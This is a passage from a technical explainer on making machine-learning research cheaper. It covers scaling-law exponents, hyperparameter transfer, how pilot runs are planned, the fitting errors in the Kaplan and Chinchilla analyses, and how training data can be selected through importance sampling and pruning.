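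The pattern is striking, but Sutton selected cases in which the general method won. His vision example also retains some structure, since deep networks for images kept convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in a picture. Researchers dropped detailed knowledge of the subject but kept broad assumptions. Sutton's economic premise, that computation keeps getting cheaper, is also weaker for today's developers. Better hardware explains little of the growth in compute between AlexNet and NASNet-A, and the price of renting chips has recently risen, so developers who want more compute now have to spend more.

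In *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak gives a different reason for the success of flexible models. In 1992, Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat predicted that neural networks would fail at difficult perception tasks unless designers hard-wired the important properties. They reasoned from the bias-variance trade-off, in which a rigid model makes systematic errors (bias) and a flexible one fits the noise in its sample (variance). They therefore expected that a network flexible enough to recognize objects would need an impractical number of examples. The prediction was wrong, and modern transformers, the networks behind language models, have even less built in than the networks of that time.

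Barak thinks the trade-off describes fitting one curve to one dataset, whereas training a large network is more like teaching a student. A classical estimate can get worse when half of its data come from a different process, but a student doesn't get worse at calculus by also practicing algebra. Networks trained on unlabeled data resemble the student, since more varied data generally improve them and what they learn is useful for many tasks. In one experiment, Barak and coauthors joined the early layers of a network trained without labels to the later layers of one trained with labels. The combined network lost little accuracy, which suggests that the two original networks had learned to represent images in similar ways.

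Flexible models affect the cost of research mainly because they can be reused. The fourth-power growth in compute applies to improving at one task. If a single large training run produces a model that handles thousands of tasks, the compute per task can still be low, while experts would have to design a structured model for each task separately. Returns still diminish, because the loss of language models falls slowly with compute. Barak himself calls the student comparison imperfect and suspects that no full theory of deep learning exists.

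Flexible models may also require fewer experiments. Lavie and colleagues fitted polynomials to three target functions. Accuracy depended heavily on choosing the right number of coefficients when there were fewer coefficients than data points, but any sufficiently large number worked well when there were many more. They conclude that developers who can train a costly model only once should choose an overparameterized one, because it needs less tuning. This result is only suggestive for language models, which usually have more data than parameters.

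### Why expert structure wins early and loses later

A simple formula accounts for both the simulation and Sutton's history. The squared error of a flexible model shrinks as data accumulate. A structured model has less to learn, but if one of its assumptions is wrong, part of its error is permanent:

structured error ≈ b + s/n

flexible error ≈ f/n

Here b is the structured model's permanent error, and s and f measure how much the structured and flexible models each have to learn. The flexible model becomes more accurate when n exceeds (f − s)/b.

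Suppose the noise and the explainable variation each have a variance of 1. An expert's regression with 10 variables that misses a tenth of the explainable variation has s = 10 and b = 0.1. Ordinary least squares on 1,000 variables has f = 1,000 and becomes more accurate than the expert's regression at about 9,900 observations. The lasso has an f of about 69 and becomes more accurate at about 590. Halving the permanent error b doubles both sample sizes, and if the expert's regression misses nothing, it remains more accurate than the flexible models however much data there is. Language models train on trillions of tokens, so even a slightly wrong assumption about language eventually adds more error than it removes.

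Correct structure doesn't always reduce computing either. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a review by 12 statisticians, describes problems in which the data contain enough information to find a hidden pattern but no known fast algorithm can find it. One example is a group of people who all know one another, hidden in a large random network of acquaintances. The group can be big enough to identify in principle but far too small for any known efficient method to find. In such cases, fully exploiting the structure reduces the data needed but increases the computing.

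### What sets the rate of improvement

Structure could lower the loss by a constant factor or make it fall faster as compute grows. Lavie and colleagues cite evidence that building in symmetry greatly improves the constant but slightly worsens the exponent. Suppose a structured model starts with half the reducible loss of a flexible one, but its exponent is lower by 0.02. The flexible model catches up only after compute has grown by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. If the exponents differ by 0.1, it catches up after compute has grown by a factor of about 1,000.

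Researchers disagree about what determines the exponent. A common explanation is that language contains patterns ranging from very common to very rare, and models learn the common ones first, so later gains come from ever rarer patterns. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) derives this for simplified networks that learn each pattern in a sudden step. If the patterns' strengths follow a power law, the steps add up to a power law too.

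Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the exponent from the text itself. To make use of a word n tokens back, a model must detect its statistical link to the next token. That link weakens with distance as n^(−β), while the random error in measuring it from P tokens of text shrinks as 1/√P. Setting the two equal gives the greatest usable distance, which is proportional to P^(1/(2β)). Looking further back makes the next token easier to predict, and the remaining excess uncertainty falls as n^(−γ). Combining the two gives

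excess loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories, the measured values were γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which give a predicted exponent of 0.185. Halving the excess loss would then take about 42 times as much text. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Small transformers trained on each collection improved at rates consistent with these predictions. However, the test covered usable distances of only a few tens of tokens, while leading models handle texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

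If this theory is right, many deep architectures share an exponent that the text determines, while shallow networks do worse. There may be exceptions. On artificial data with a simple hierarchical grammar, convolutional networks beat transformers because they treat a pattern the same way wherever it occurs. It is unknown whether any built-in structure could give a similar advantage on natural language.

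Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the exponents hardly depend on the data. The function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities makes gradients shrink as predictions become more confident, so one part of the loss falls only in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time. A second part is inversely proportional to the network's width, and a third to its depth. Because the number of parameters grows as width squared times depth, the sum of the second and third parts is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of parameters when the network has the best shape. Dividing compute optimally between parameters and data then makes the reducible loss inversely proportional to the sixth root of compute.

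| Basis of the estimate | Quantity halved | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of Thompson and colleagues | Prediction error | 16 times |
| Formula fitted to Chinchilla's pilot runs | Loss above the minimum possible | 49 times |
| Theory of Liu and Gore | Loss above the minimum possible | 64 times |
| ImageNet data of Thompson and colleagues | Share of photographs misclassified | about 500 times |

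In Liu and Gore's theory, better architectures and data can change only the coefficients, but lowering the overall coefficient by 10% would have the same effect as using (1/0.9)⁶, or about 1.9, times the compute at every scale. The theory also suggests that developers can skip some pilot runs, such as those for tuning the ratio of width to depth. For models like Chinchilla, the best ratio is about 64, but any ratio from 20 to 180 adds less than 5% to the reducible loss.

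Existing measurements don't settle the dispute. Two fits to the Chinchilla data give data exponents of 0.28 and 0.37, one below and one above Liu and Gore's one-third. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still lists explanations based on data, architecture and training method as possible.

Maleki and colleagues see an opportunity for statisticians, because few researchers can afford the experiments needed to fit scaling laws. Theory could identify which properties of the data determine the exponents, predict when the laws fail and show how the constants depend on settings such as batch size. So far, rigorous results cover linear regression, networks with random fixed features and some shallow networks, but not transformers, so theory can't yet replace pilot runs.

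### Where structure still pays

Structured models remain the better choice when data are scarce and experts can be confident about the structure. A tested example comes from particle physics, where collisions produce sprays of particles called jets. The order in which a file lists a jet's particles has no physical meaning, yet ten particles can be listed in 3.6 million orders. A generic network has to learn from examples that these orders are equivalent, while Energy Flow Networks and ParticleNet, two designs for classifying jets, are built to give the same output for every order. Lavie and colleagues report that such networks perform strongly with relatively few parameters.

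Developers can also impose a symmetry on an existing model by averaging its predictions. Suppose the right answer for an image is 10 whichever way it is turned, and a model predicts 8, 9, 11 and 14 for four rotations. The squared errors average 5.5, but the mean prediction, 10.5, has a squared error of 0.25. For squared error and other convex losses, the loss of the mean prediction is never higher than the average loss of the separate predictions. Averaging takes four forward passes instead of one.

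Adapting a large model to a narrow task is another case with little data. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original parameters and assumes that the change needed in each large table of parameters can be written as the product of two thin tables. For a table of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers and a thickness of 16, this leaves about 262,000 numbers to train instead of 67 million. Experiments have found that LoRA performs on par with adapting every parameter, according to Maleki and colleagues, although developers still choose the thickness largely by trial and error. Compute falls by only about a third, from about 6N to 4N operations per token, because the forward pass and half of the backward pass still run through the whole model.

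Sometimes the time or money needed to run a model determines which kind to use. Particle colliders need decisions within microseconds about which collisions to record, so only small networks are fast enough. Thompson and colleagues report that a large European supermarket chain dropped a deep-learning system that had markedly improved its predictions of what customers would buy, because executives judged it too expensive to train and run. A small final model may still take a lot of compute to train, since developers often train a large network first and then compress it.

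Frontier developers predict the results of training runs with a highly structured model, a scaling-law formula with just five constants. Each observation is a complete run, so data are scarce. Like the expert regression, the formula may have the wrong form. If it is even slightly wrong, more pilot runs of the same size won't remove the error, and extrapolating to a run hundreds of times larger can magnify it.

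## Planning small experiments before a large run

Before a large run, a developer must choose the hyperparameters and decide how to divide the compute between parameters and tokens. Pilot runs inform both choices, but they can cost as much as a final run. One research group trained more than 3,700 language models to learn how the best learning rate and batch size change with scale. This took nearly a million H800 GPU-hours, according to *Efficiently Estimating Optimal Hyperparameter Scaling Laws through Power-Law Entropy Search* (Chen, Ament and colleagues, 2026). At $2 an hour, this would cost about $2 million, compared with $1.3 million for a run of Chinchilla's size. The results can also go out of date when developers change the architecture.

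The group used grid search, which trains a model with every combination of the listed settings. Ten learning rates, ten batch sizes and ten model sizes require 1,000 runs, and many of them test settings that a few earlier runs could have ruled out.

### Stopping bad runs early

Successive halving spends less on bad settings. In the version in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015), the developer trains every candidate for a short time, discards the worse half, trains the survivors further and repeats until one remains. Each round gets the same share of the budget. With eight learning rates and 24 units of compute, there are three rounds:

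| Round | Candidates | Compute for each | Compute for the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The winner has received 7 units by the end. Training all eight candidates that far would have taken 56 units, so halving saves 57%. The saving grows with the number of candidates. With 64 candidates, halving takes 384 units instead of 4,032 and saves more than 90%. A developer who doesn't know what budget the search needs can start with a small one and double it until the search succeeds. In the worst case, this uses twice the budget that would have been enough.

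Successive halving fails when early losses rank the candidates wrongly, which often happens when the candidates differ in size. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, after 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a model with 100 million parameters has a loss of 3.68 and one with a billion parameters has a loss of 4.65. After 100 times as much compute, the larger model has the lower loss, 2.63 compared with 2.81, but successive halving would already have discarded it.

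### Predicting the results of untested settings

Successive halving also treats each candidate in isolation, although a run at one learning rate says a good deal about similar rates. Bayesian optimization uses this information. After each run, it updates a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that gives every untested setting a predicted loss and a standard deviation. The model assumes that similar settings have similar losses, with a correlation ρ that weakens with distance. After a single run with no noise, the formulas for an untested setting are short:

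predicted deviation = ρ × observed deviation

standard deviation = s × √(1 − ρ²)

Suppose that before any runs, the model's prediction of the loss at each learning rate has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the first run's loss is 0.10 lower than expected. For a nearby learning rate whose loss has a correlation of 0.8 with the first, the model then predicts a loss 0.08 lower than originally expected, with a standard deviation of 0.03. For a distant rate with a correlation of 0.2, it predicts a loss 0.02 lower, with a standard deviation of 0.049.

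The developer uses a second rule to choose the next run. A common one is to try the setting with the lowest plausible loss, meaning the prediction minus two standard deviations. The nearby rate could plausibly improve the loss by 0.14 and the distant one by 0.118, so the developer tries the nearby rate. If the first run had been only 0.04 better than expected, the possible improvements would be 0.092 and 0.106, and the developer would try the distant rate instead. Following this rule leads the developer to search near good results and move away from mediocre ones.

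A developer planning a large run needs more than the best setting for one small model. Chen and colleagues assume that the best value θ of a hyperparameter follows a power law,

θ = c × N^α × D^β

and choose runs to pin down its three constants, which are unrelated to those in the loss formula. Their method draws many possible loss surfaces from the Gaussian process and finds the best learning rate on each, at several model sizes. If the answers vary widely, the constants are still uncertain. The next run is the one expected to reduce that uncertainty most per unit of compute, which favors small models.

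Chen and colleagues tested this method on synthetic data, on a model fitted to earlier runs, and on real training runs of models with 9.4 million to 600 million parameters, at 20 tokens per parameter. In all three settings, it found accurate power laws with less than a tenth of the compute that grid search and other standard methods needed. Developers can also use its uncertainty estimate to decide when to stop. However, the method assumes that the power law is correct, and the largest real training run used less than a ten-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute.

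### Copying settings from a small model to a large one

Developers fit a power law because the best settings usually change with model size. In an experiment in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best learning rate for a simple image classifier changed by roughly a factor of ten as the width of its layers grew from 256 to 8,192. The largest network performed very badly or failed to train at the learning rate that was best for the smallest.

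This happens because of how sums grow. Each number in a layer is a weighted sum of the n numbers in the layer before. At the start of training the parameters are random, so the terms partly cancel and the sum grows only as √n. Developers compensate by giving wider networks smaller starting parameters. Training then changes each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, so the effects of these changes add up and their sum grows as n. At the same learning rate, a network 32 times as wide can change about 32 times as much in a single step.

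The maximal update parametrization, or muP, corrects for this layer by layer. Under Adam, a widely used rule for updating parameters, muP divides the learning rates of the middle and output layers by the width and leaves the input layer's rate unchanged. It also gives the output layer smaller starting parameters. The developer tunes one master learning rate, and muP derives the others from it. With muP, the best master rate for the image classifier at a width of 128 was also the best at 8,192.

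The team then tuned a language model of 40 million parameters and copied its settings to one of 6.7 billion, which outperformed the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. The search used 7% as much compute as training the large model. Training the small model on the same number of tokens takes about 0.6% as much, so the search used enough compute for about a dozen full-length runs or many more short ones. The comparison with GPT-3 shows that the copied settings were good, but not that they were the best possible.

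Later work has found several limits:

- Depth. The theory covers width, and *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that the best rate settles at a constant as multilayer networks get wider. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) tuned a 12-layer image model and copied its learning rate to larger ones. The rate worked well for wider models of the same depth, but a much deeper model learned too little, and its accuracy stalled in the middle of training. The steps were probably too large for its deepest part.
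- Length of training. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that longer runs need a lower rate even with muP, and corrects for this with a cube-root rule. A run 1,000 times as long as the pilot run would need a tenth of the rate. The test covered only a fourfold range, from 5,000 to 20,000 steps, so this would be a long extrapolation.
- Size of the pilot model. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extends the scheme to all the properties in its title and applies it to a model of 7.2 billion parameters. It also reports that learning rates tuned on models that are too small are suboptimal for large ones.

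The reason muP works is also in doubt. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that its assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training a language model. After that, weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, keeps the updates comparable across widths. In their account, muP acts mainly as a form of warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises from near zero, and a different warmup schedule can largely replace it. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise cites evidence that muP helps mostly early in training and that longer runs need an adjustment to weight decay. The original 2022 muP paper listed weight decay among the settings that don't transfer. A developer who copies only the learning rate may therefore omit the setting that matters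 most in a long run.

### Where to place the pilot runs

Once the hyperparameters are settled, the planner needs pilot runs that show how loss depends on parameters and tokens. The choice of runs matters as much as their number. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (Jha, Onuţu and colleagues, 2026) fitted a scaling law to 14 observations and then to two different sets of four. One set gave nearly the same curve as all 14, while the other gave a clearly different one.

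Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics that studies where to take measurements. Suppose that loss falls linearly with the logarithm of compute, and that each measured loss has a random error with standard deviation σ. A planner makes six runs between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP to predict the loss at 10²². If the runs are evenly spaced on the logarithmic scale, the prediction has a standard deviation of 1.84σ. With three runs at each end, the standard deviation drops to 1.29σ, because widely separated points determine the slope more precisely. Matching that precision with evenly spaced runs would take 15 of them.

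However, the design with runs at the two ends uses 1.8 times as much compute, because a run at the top of the range uses 100 times as much as one at the bottom. It also can't show whether the line bends in between. Scaling laws do bend, and the best places to measure then depend on the constants the planner is trying to estimate.

Several sets of constants can also fit the same runs. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) used the usual method to fit the five-constant Chinchilla formula to four published collections of pilot runs, then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the compute of the largest pilot run, the fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in their predictions of the compute needed to reach a given loss.

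Part of this spread came from poor fitting, since the usual procedure left an error 2% to 180% above the minimum. But better fitting doesn't always remove it. In a synthetic example, two fits within 1% of the minimum error still differed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore propose an algorithm that finds all the good fits. It calculates a lower limit on the error for whole ranges of constants, discards the ranges that can't contain a good fit, and divides the rest into smaller ones. The planner then gets a guaranteed range of predictions instead of a single number.

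### SL², step by step

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, use disagreement between fits to choose the next pilot run. Their method, SL², starts with a list of possible runs, the cost of each and a target region, meaning the large runs whose loss the planner wants to predict. It then works as follows:

1. Make the cheapest runs on the list, 2.5 times as many as the law has constants.
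2. Fit the law from 64 different starting points. Keep the distinct fits that result, and weight each by how plausible it is given the data.
3. Calculate the uncertainty about the target region.
4. For each remaining run, estimate how much its result would reduce that uncertainty, averaging over the results that the current fits predict.
5. Make the run with the best score, add its result to the data and return to step 2 until the budget is spent.

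The uncertainty in step 3 has two parts:

uncertainty = average variance within each fit + variance between the fits

Suppose two equally plausible fits predict losses of 2.00 and 2.10 for the large run, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. The variance within each fit is 0.02², or 0.0004. Each prediction is 0.05 from their mean, so the variance between the fits is 0.05², or 0.0025. Most of the total variance of 0.0029 therefore comes from uncertainty about which fit is right. A small run for which the two fits predict clearly different losses would reduce that uncertainty most.

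The score divides the expected reduction by the cost raised to the power 0.4:

score = expected reduction in uncertainty ÷ cost^0.4

A run that uses ten times as much compute must remove 2.5 times as much uncertainty to get the same score. If the power were 1, it would have to remove ten times as much, and the method would rarely choose the larger runs, which are closer to the target.

Li and colleagues tested SL² on 65 scaling laws in eight tasks, including choosing the learning rate and batch size, the vocabulary, the mix of data and the number of experts in a mixture-of-experts model. They compared it with five other ways of choosing runs. Three were simple: random choice, always taking the run that needs the least compute, and random choice weighted toward runs that need less compute. The other two came from classical experimental design and rely on a single best fit. D-optimal design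 reduces the overall uncertainty about the constants, while V-optimal design reduces the variance of predictions in the target region.

Li and colleagues measured accuracy by R² in the target region, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average loss. They cut off values below −1. The table gives the average over the eight tasks. The small budget was 1% of the compute for all the runs and the large one 10%, except in two tasks whose runs used similar amounts of compute, where the budgets were 20% and 50%.

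| Way of choosing runs | Average R², small budget | Average R², large budget |
|---|---|---|
| SL² | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| V-optimal design | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| D-optimal design | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Random, weighted toward cheap runs | −0.32 | 0.34 |
| Random | −0.46 | 0.34 |
| Cheapest first | −0.51 | 0.29 |
| All the runs | | 0.71 |

With the large budget, SL² matched or beat every other method on each task, but its lead over V-optimal design was small. Most of the benefit comes from aiming at the target region, which both methods do, and tracking several fits adds little. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that removing the variance between fits from the score usually did less harm than removing the variance within them.

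SL² also beat the fit to all the runs. This is possible because the laws are only approximations, so including runs far from the target can make the curve less accurate near it. Fitting only the half of the runs that used more compute gave an average of 0.61, so leaving out the low-compute runs doesn't by itself explain the result.

Predictions were worse than average for learning rate and batch size, where R² was 0.22 with the large budget and −0.66 with the small one. In one example from this task, SL² still found near-optimal settings for a billion-parameter model with 1% of the budget. Finding the settings with the lowest loss can be much easier than predicting the loss for all settings.

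Li and colleagues trained no new models to test SL². It chose from experiments that others had already run, then received the recorded loss for each choice. A real planner must also list the possible runs, handle crashes and wait for each result before choosing the next run. If each pilot run takes a day, 100 runs in sequence take more than three months, while a large cluster could train a whole grid at once. Li and colleagues leave choosing runs in batches to future work. They also warn that SL² may be unreliable if loss changes abruptly at a scale beyond the pilot runs.

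### Filling in the grid and cutting runs short

Jha and colleagues save compute in another way, by using Bayesian optimization to look for the best runs. A law for the best loss at each level of compute uses only the best run at that level, so most runs in a grid serve only to find it. Their method starts at the lowest level of compute and moves up a level only after it has results from the levels below. Its Gaussian process then predicts the loss for the combinations nobody has run, and the planner fits the law to the completed grid.

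Jha and colleagues report using 10 to 100 times less compute than the full grid. With 1% of the grid's compute, the predicted loss at 10²⁹ FLOP differed from the full grid's prediction by 1.6% on average. At a loss of 2, that is 0.03, about the same as the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. The difference fell to 0.4% with 5% of the compute and to 0.06% with 10%, so using 5% to 10% is much safer than using 1%. These figures measure agreement with the full grid's prediction, which may itself be wrong so far beyond the grid's largest run. This test also replayed existing experiments.

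In *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning*, Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2026) apply successive halving to the pilot runs. To avoid discarding large models too early, they predict each model's final loss from its learning curve, the record of its loss during training, and keep the models with the lowest predictions. They fit one Gaussian process to all the curves, so the curves of small models that have already leveled off help predict those of large models. All the surviving models train in parallel, so the planner waits only between rounds.

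The method was tested on 90 learning curves from language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. With 20 models, it used 98.7% less compute than training every model fully. At the prices in the Chinchilla example, that lowers the cost from about $1,700 to $22, so these experiments were far smaller than a frontier developer's. Where plain halving missed the best model, predicting the curves lowered the final loss by 2% to 3%, but the scaling laws were about equally accurate with or without prediction. A team that only wants a scaling law can probably use plain halving.

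Of these, only the method from Chen and colleagues chooses new training runs as it goes along, but it estimates the best hyperparameters rather than the loss of a large model.

### How Kaplan's law misdirected large budgets

The best-known planning error in the field came from a badly fitted scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that most additional compute should go into larger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens. Developers followed this advice, and by 2022 they had trained many of the largest models on about 300 billion tokens regardless of size. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, was trained on half a token per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

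*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* traced the error by reproducing the 2020 experiment and making one correction at a time. Each row of the table adds a correction and shows what the resulting law prescribes for ten times the compute. Kaplan's published advice was less extreme than the first row because his team had partly adjusted for batch size.

| Setup | Growth in parameters | Growth in tokens |
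|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 experiment | 6.8 times | 1.5 times |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 5.1 times | 2.0 times |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 4.0 times | 2.5 times |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 3.7 times | 2.7 times |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with no decay | 3.1 times | 3.2 times |

All the errors distorted the results for small models most. Kaplan and colleagues left out the compute of the last layer, which is about 10% of the total in the larger models of the reproduction but about 90% in the smallest. Very small models therefore appeared to need less compute than they did, and seemed to be the best choice on low compute budgets. The warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. At low budgets this was more text than a model should have used in its whole run, so the experiment favored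 tiny models that could get through the warmup. The batch size was also fixed, so models on low budgets trained for only a few hundred steps. In each case the best size came out too small at low budgets and roughly right at higher ones. The line through these points was too steep, and extending it to frontier budgets gave models that were far too large.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected a different cause, that the 2020 team hadn't matched the decay of the learning rate to the length of each run. Matching it turned out to change the law only slightly. But their own experiments avoided the other problems. Most of their more than 400 models had over 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million, and at that size a fixed warmup or an uncounted layer matters much less. They analyzed the runs in three ways:

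- They found the model with the lowest loss at each level of compute along the training curves.
- They trained models of different sizes at nine fixed budgets and located the best size at each.
- They fitted the five-constant formula to all the results.

In these analyses, the best number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate.

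Under the corrected formula, about half of Gopher's training compute would have been enough to match it, if divided well between model size and training data. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that moving from Kaplan's law to Chinchilla's was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute at 2023 scale. The gain increases with scale because the two laws diverge. Their estimate assumes that developers had followed Kaplan's law closely, which isn't known for many models.

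Finding the error needed little compute. One set of runs in the reproduction took 1.54 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about $350 at the prices of the Chinchilla example. The search for better hyperparameters cost about $460, and the team later concluded that smaller models would have given similar settings for a fourteenth of that. The small models in the 2020 experiment were not properly tuned, although tuning them is the cheapest part of a scaling study.

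### Errors in the Chinchilla analysis

When Hoffmann and colleagues fit the full formula, they reported that the exponent for parameters lay between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the runs from the colors of the points in a published chart and found that the 80% interval should be about 50 times wider. Because precision improves with the square root of the number of runs, an interval as narrow as the reported one would take about 600,000 runs.

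The cause was a small programming choice. The fitting program adjusted the constants until the error stopped improving noticeably. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the error over the runs instead of summing it, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped too early. They measured uncertainty with the bootstrap, which repeats the fit on random resamples of the data and records how much the answer varies. These fits also stopped almost where they began, so the answers barely varied and the result looked extremely precise. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirmed that the interval should be more than forty times wider. It also produced a similarly narrow interval by using a common shortcut, starting every resampled fit from the finished one.

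The main conclusion held, since the corrected exponent is 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.02. Chinchilla itself was also unaffected, because its 20 tokens per parameter agreed with the other two analyses, while the faulty fit implied about 70. A developer who relied on that fit for a run of Chinchilla's size would have trained too small a model and wasted about a seventh of the compute, or $190,000 of the run's $1.3 million cost.

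Many developers estimate the best model size for each fixed compute budget by training models of several sizes, fitting a parabola to their losses and taking its lowest point. The true curve is only approximately a parabola. Unless the scaling exponents for parameters and tokens are equal, the curve is steeper on one side, so the parabola's lowest point misses the true minimum. The error grows if the tested sizes cover a wide range or aren't centered on the best one.

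*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies two methods, fitting parabolas and fitting the formula directly, to the pilot runs for Meta's Llama 3, whose largest version took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The parabolas gave a token count about 60% higher than the direct fit did, and training on that many tokens would waste 6.5% of the compute. The paper values the waste at $1.4 million, with a 90% interval of $0.4 million to $2.9 million. At the prices used in the Chinchilla example, a run of that size would cost $85 million and the waste would be $5.5 million.

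Better pilot runs can largely prevent this error. When Czech and colleagues removed the sets of runs that were off-center or had too little curvature, the two kinds of fit nearly agreed. They also made the direct fit easier by searching over only the two exponents. Once those are fixed, the other three constants enter the formula linearly, and ordinary least squares can find them in one step. With two numbers to search over instead of five, the program can check a fine grid of values and is much less likely to stop at a poor fit.

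A planner can use such figures to decide how far to cut the pilot budget. Replacing a $2 million grid with a method that costs a tenth as much saves $1.8 million. If the final run costs $85 million and the less accurate fit wastes more than 2.1% of its compute, the waste exceeds the saving. A university team that will never do the large run can keep the money, but a developer planning a run of that size should probably spend much of it on larger pilot runs, which shorten the extrapolation.

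## Choosing which data to train on

Models learn much more from some text than from other text, although the scaling-law formula treats all training tokens as equal. A developer who chooses training text well can therefore save compute on both experiments and final runs.

### Drawing informative examples more often

At each training step, the computer estimates the average gradient over all the data from a small random batch. Importance sampling makes this estimate more precise by drawing some examples more often than others. Suppose there are N examples and the gradient of example i has size gᵢ. The computer draws that example with probability pᵢ and multiplies its gradient by 1/(N × pᵢ). Frequently drawn examples get smaller weights, so the estimate remains right on average. The second moment of a single draw, meaning its average squared size, is

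second moment = (1/N²) × Σ gᵢ²/pᵢ

This is smallest when the probabilities are proportional to the gradient sizes. If 10% of the examples have gradients of size 10 and the rest have gradients of size 1, the two ways of sampling give

equal probabilities: 0.1 × 10² + 0.9 × 1² = 10.9

probabilities proportional to size: (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1)² = 1.9² = 3.61

With proportional sampling, the large gradients make up 53% of the draws instead of 10%. The computer multiplies each large gradient by 0.19 and each small one by 1.9, so every weighted gradient has size 1.9. The second moment falls about threefold. The variance falls by at least the same factor, because it equals the second moment minus a quantity that is the same for both sampling methods. A batch a third as large would therefore give an equally precise estimate.

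The difficulty is that nobody knows the sizes in advance. Measuring one takes a forward and a backward pass, which is the full cost of training on the example, and the sizes change as the model learns. Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018), in *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*, derived an upper limit on the gradient's size that takes only a forward pass. Their method draws a large pool of B examples at random, scores them all, and trains on a smaller batch of b examples drawn in proportion to the scores. Counting a forward pass as 1 and a backward pass as 2, this costs B + 3b. If an ordinary batch would have to be τ times as large to be equally precise, the method saves compute when

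B + 3b < 3τb

In the example, τ is about 3. Scoring a pool of 300 and training on a batch of 100 takes 600 units of compute, as much as training on 200 ordinary examples. If the gradients mostly point in different directions, the selected batch is only as precise as about 150 ordinary examples. The rule overestimates the benefit because it omits the randomness of the pool itself. It treats the selected batch as equivalent to an ordinary batch of 300, which would take about 900 units, and so implies a saving of a third. The method saves compute only if gradient sizes are more uneven than in this example or scoring takes less compute.

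Gradient sizes in real training can vary enough to make scoring examples worthwhile. With the same training time, Katharopoulos and Fleuret reduced test error by 5% to 17% on image and sequence tasks. Their program samples uniformly at first, when all the gradients are about the same size, and switches to sampling by score only once it estimates that scoring will save more time than it takes.

Recent papers on language models try to reduce the compute needed for scoring. *OPUS* (2026) compares compressed gradients instead of full ones. *DAiSy* (2026) trains a small linear model to predict each document's usefulness from a fixed numerical summary of its text. The linear model's training targets come from the gradients of ordinary training steps, so the large model makes no extra passes.

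### What ideal pruning could achieve

Unlike importance sampling, which keeps all the data, pruning permanently discards some of it, and in theory this could change how fast the error falls as the dataset grows. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a perceptron, a very simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. A "teacher" perceptron labels random points, and a "student" must learn the boundary from them. With random data, the error is inversely proportional to the number of examples. Most new points lie far from the boundary and add little information about where it is.

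Pruning starts by briefly training a probe student and measuring how far each point lies from the probe's decision boundary. A new student then trains only on the points nearest that boundary, which are the hard ones.

If the developer keeps a fixed share of the examples, the error at first falls exponentially with the number kept, but it soon returns to the old inverse law. If the developer keeps a smaller share as the pool grows, the error can keep falling at least exponentially with the number kept, and each added example then carries about as much new information as the last. This requires an ever larger pool to choose from.

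It is better to keep hard examples when data is plentiful and easy ones when it is scarce. A model with plenty of data learns roughly where the boundary between classes lies anyway, and hard examples help it locate that boundary exactly. If there is little data, a model trained only on hard examples never learns even the rough position. Sorscher and colleagues also found this switch when they trained an image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

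The exponential gain also depends on ranking the examples accurately. If the probe's boundary is tilted by 10 degrees from the true one, keeping less than 24% of a large pool brings no further benefit. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. Real rankings are far from perfect. Sorscher and colleagues tried ten on ImageNet, and only a few let them drop about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. Dropping that many saves a fifth of the training compute if the number of passes over the data stays the same. ImageNet may be a hard case for pruning, because its makers had already removed many uninformative images. But *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues more generally that pruning by scores fails when 30% or less of the data remains, which is where the theory predicts the largest gains.

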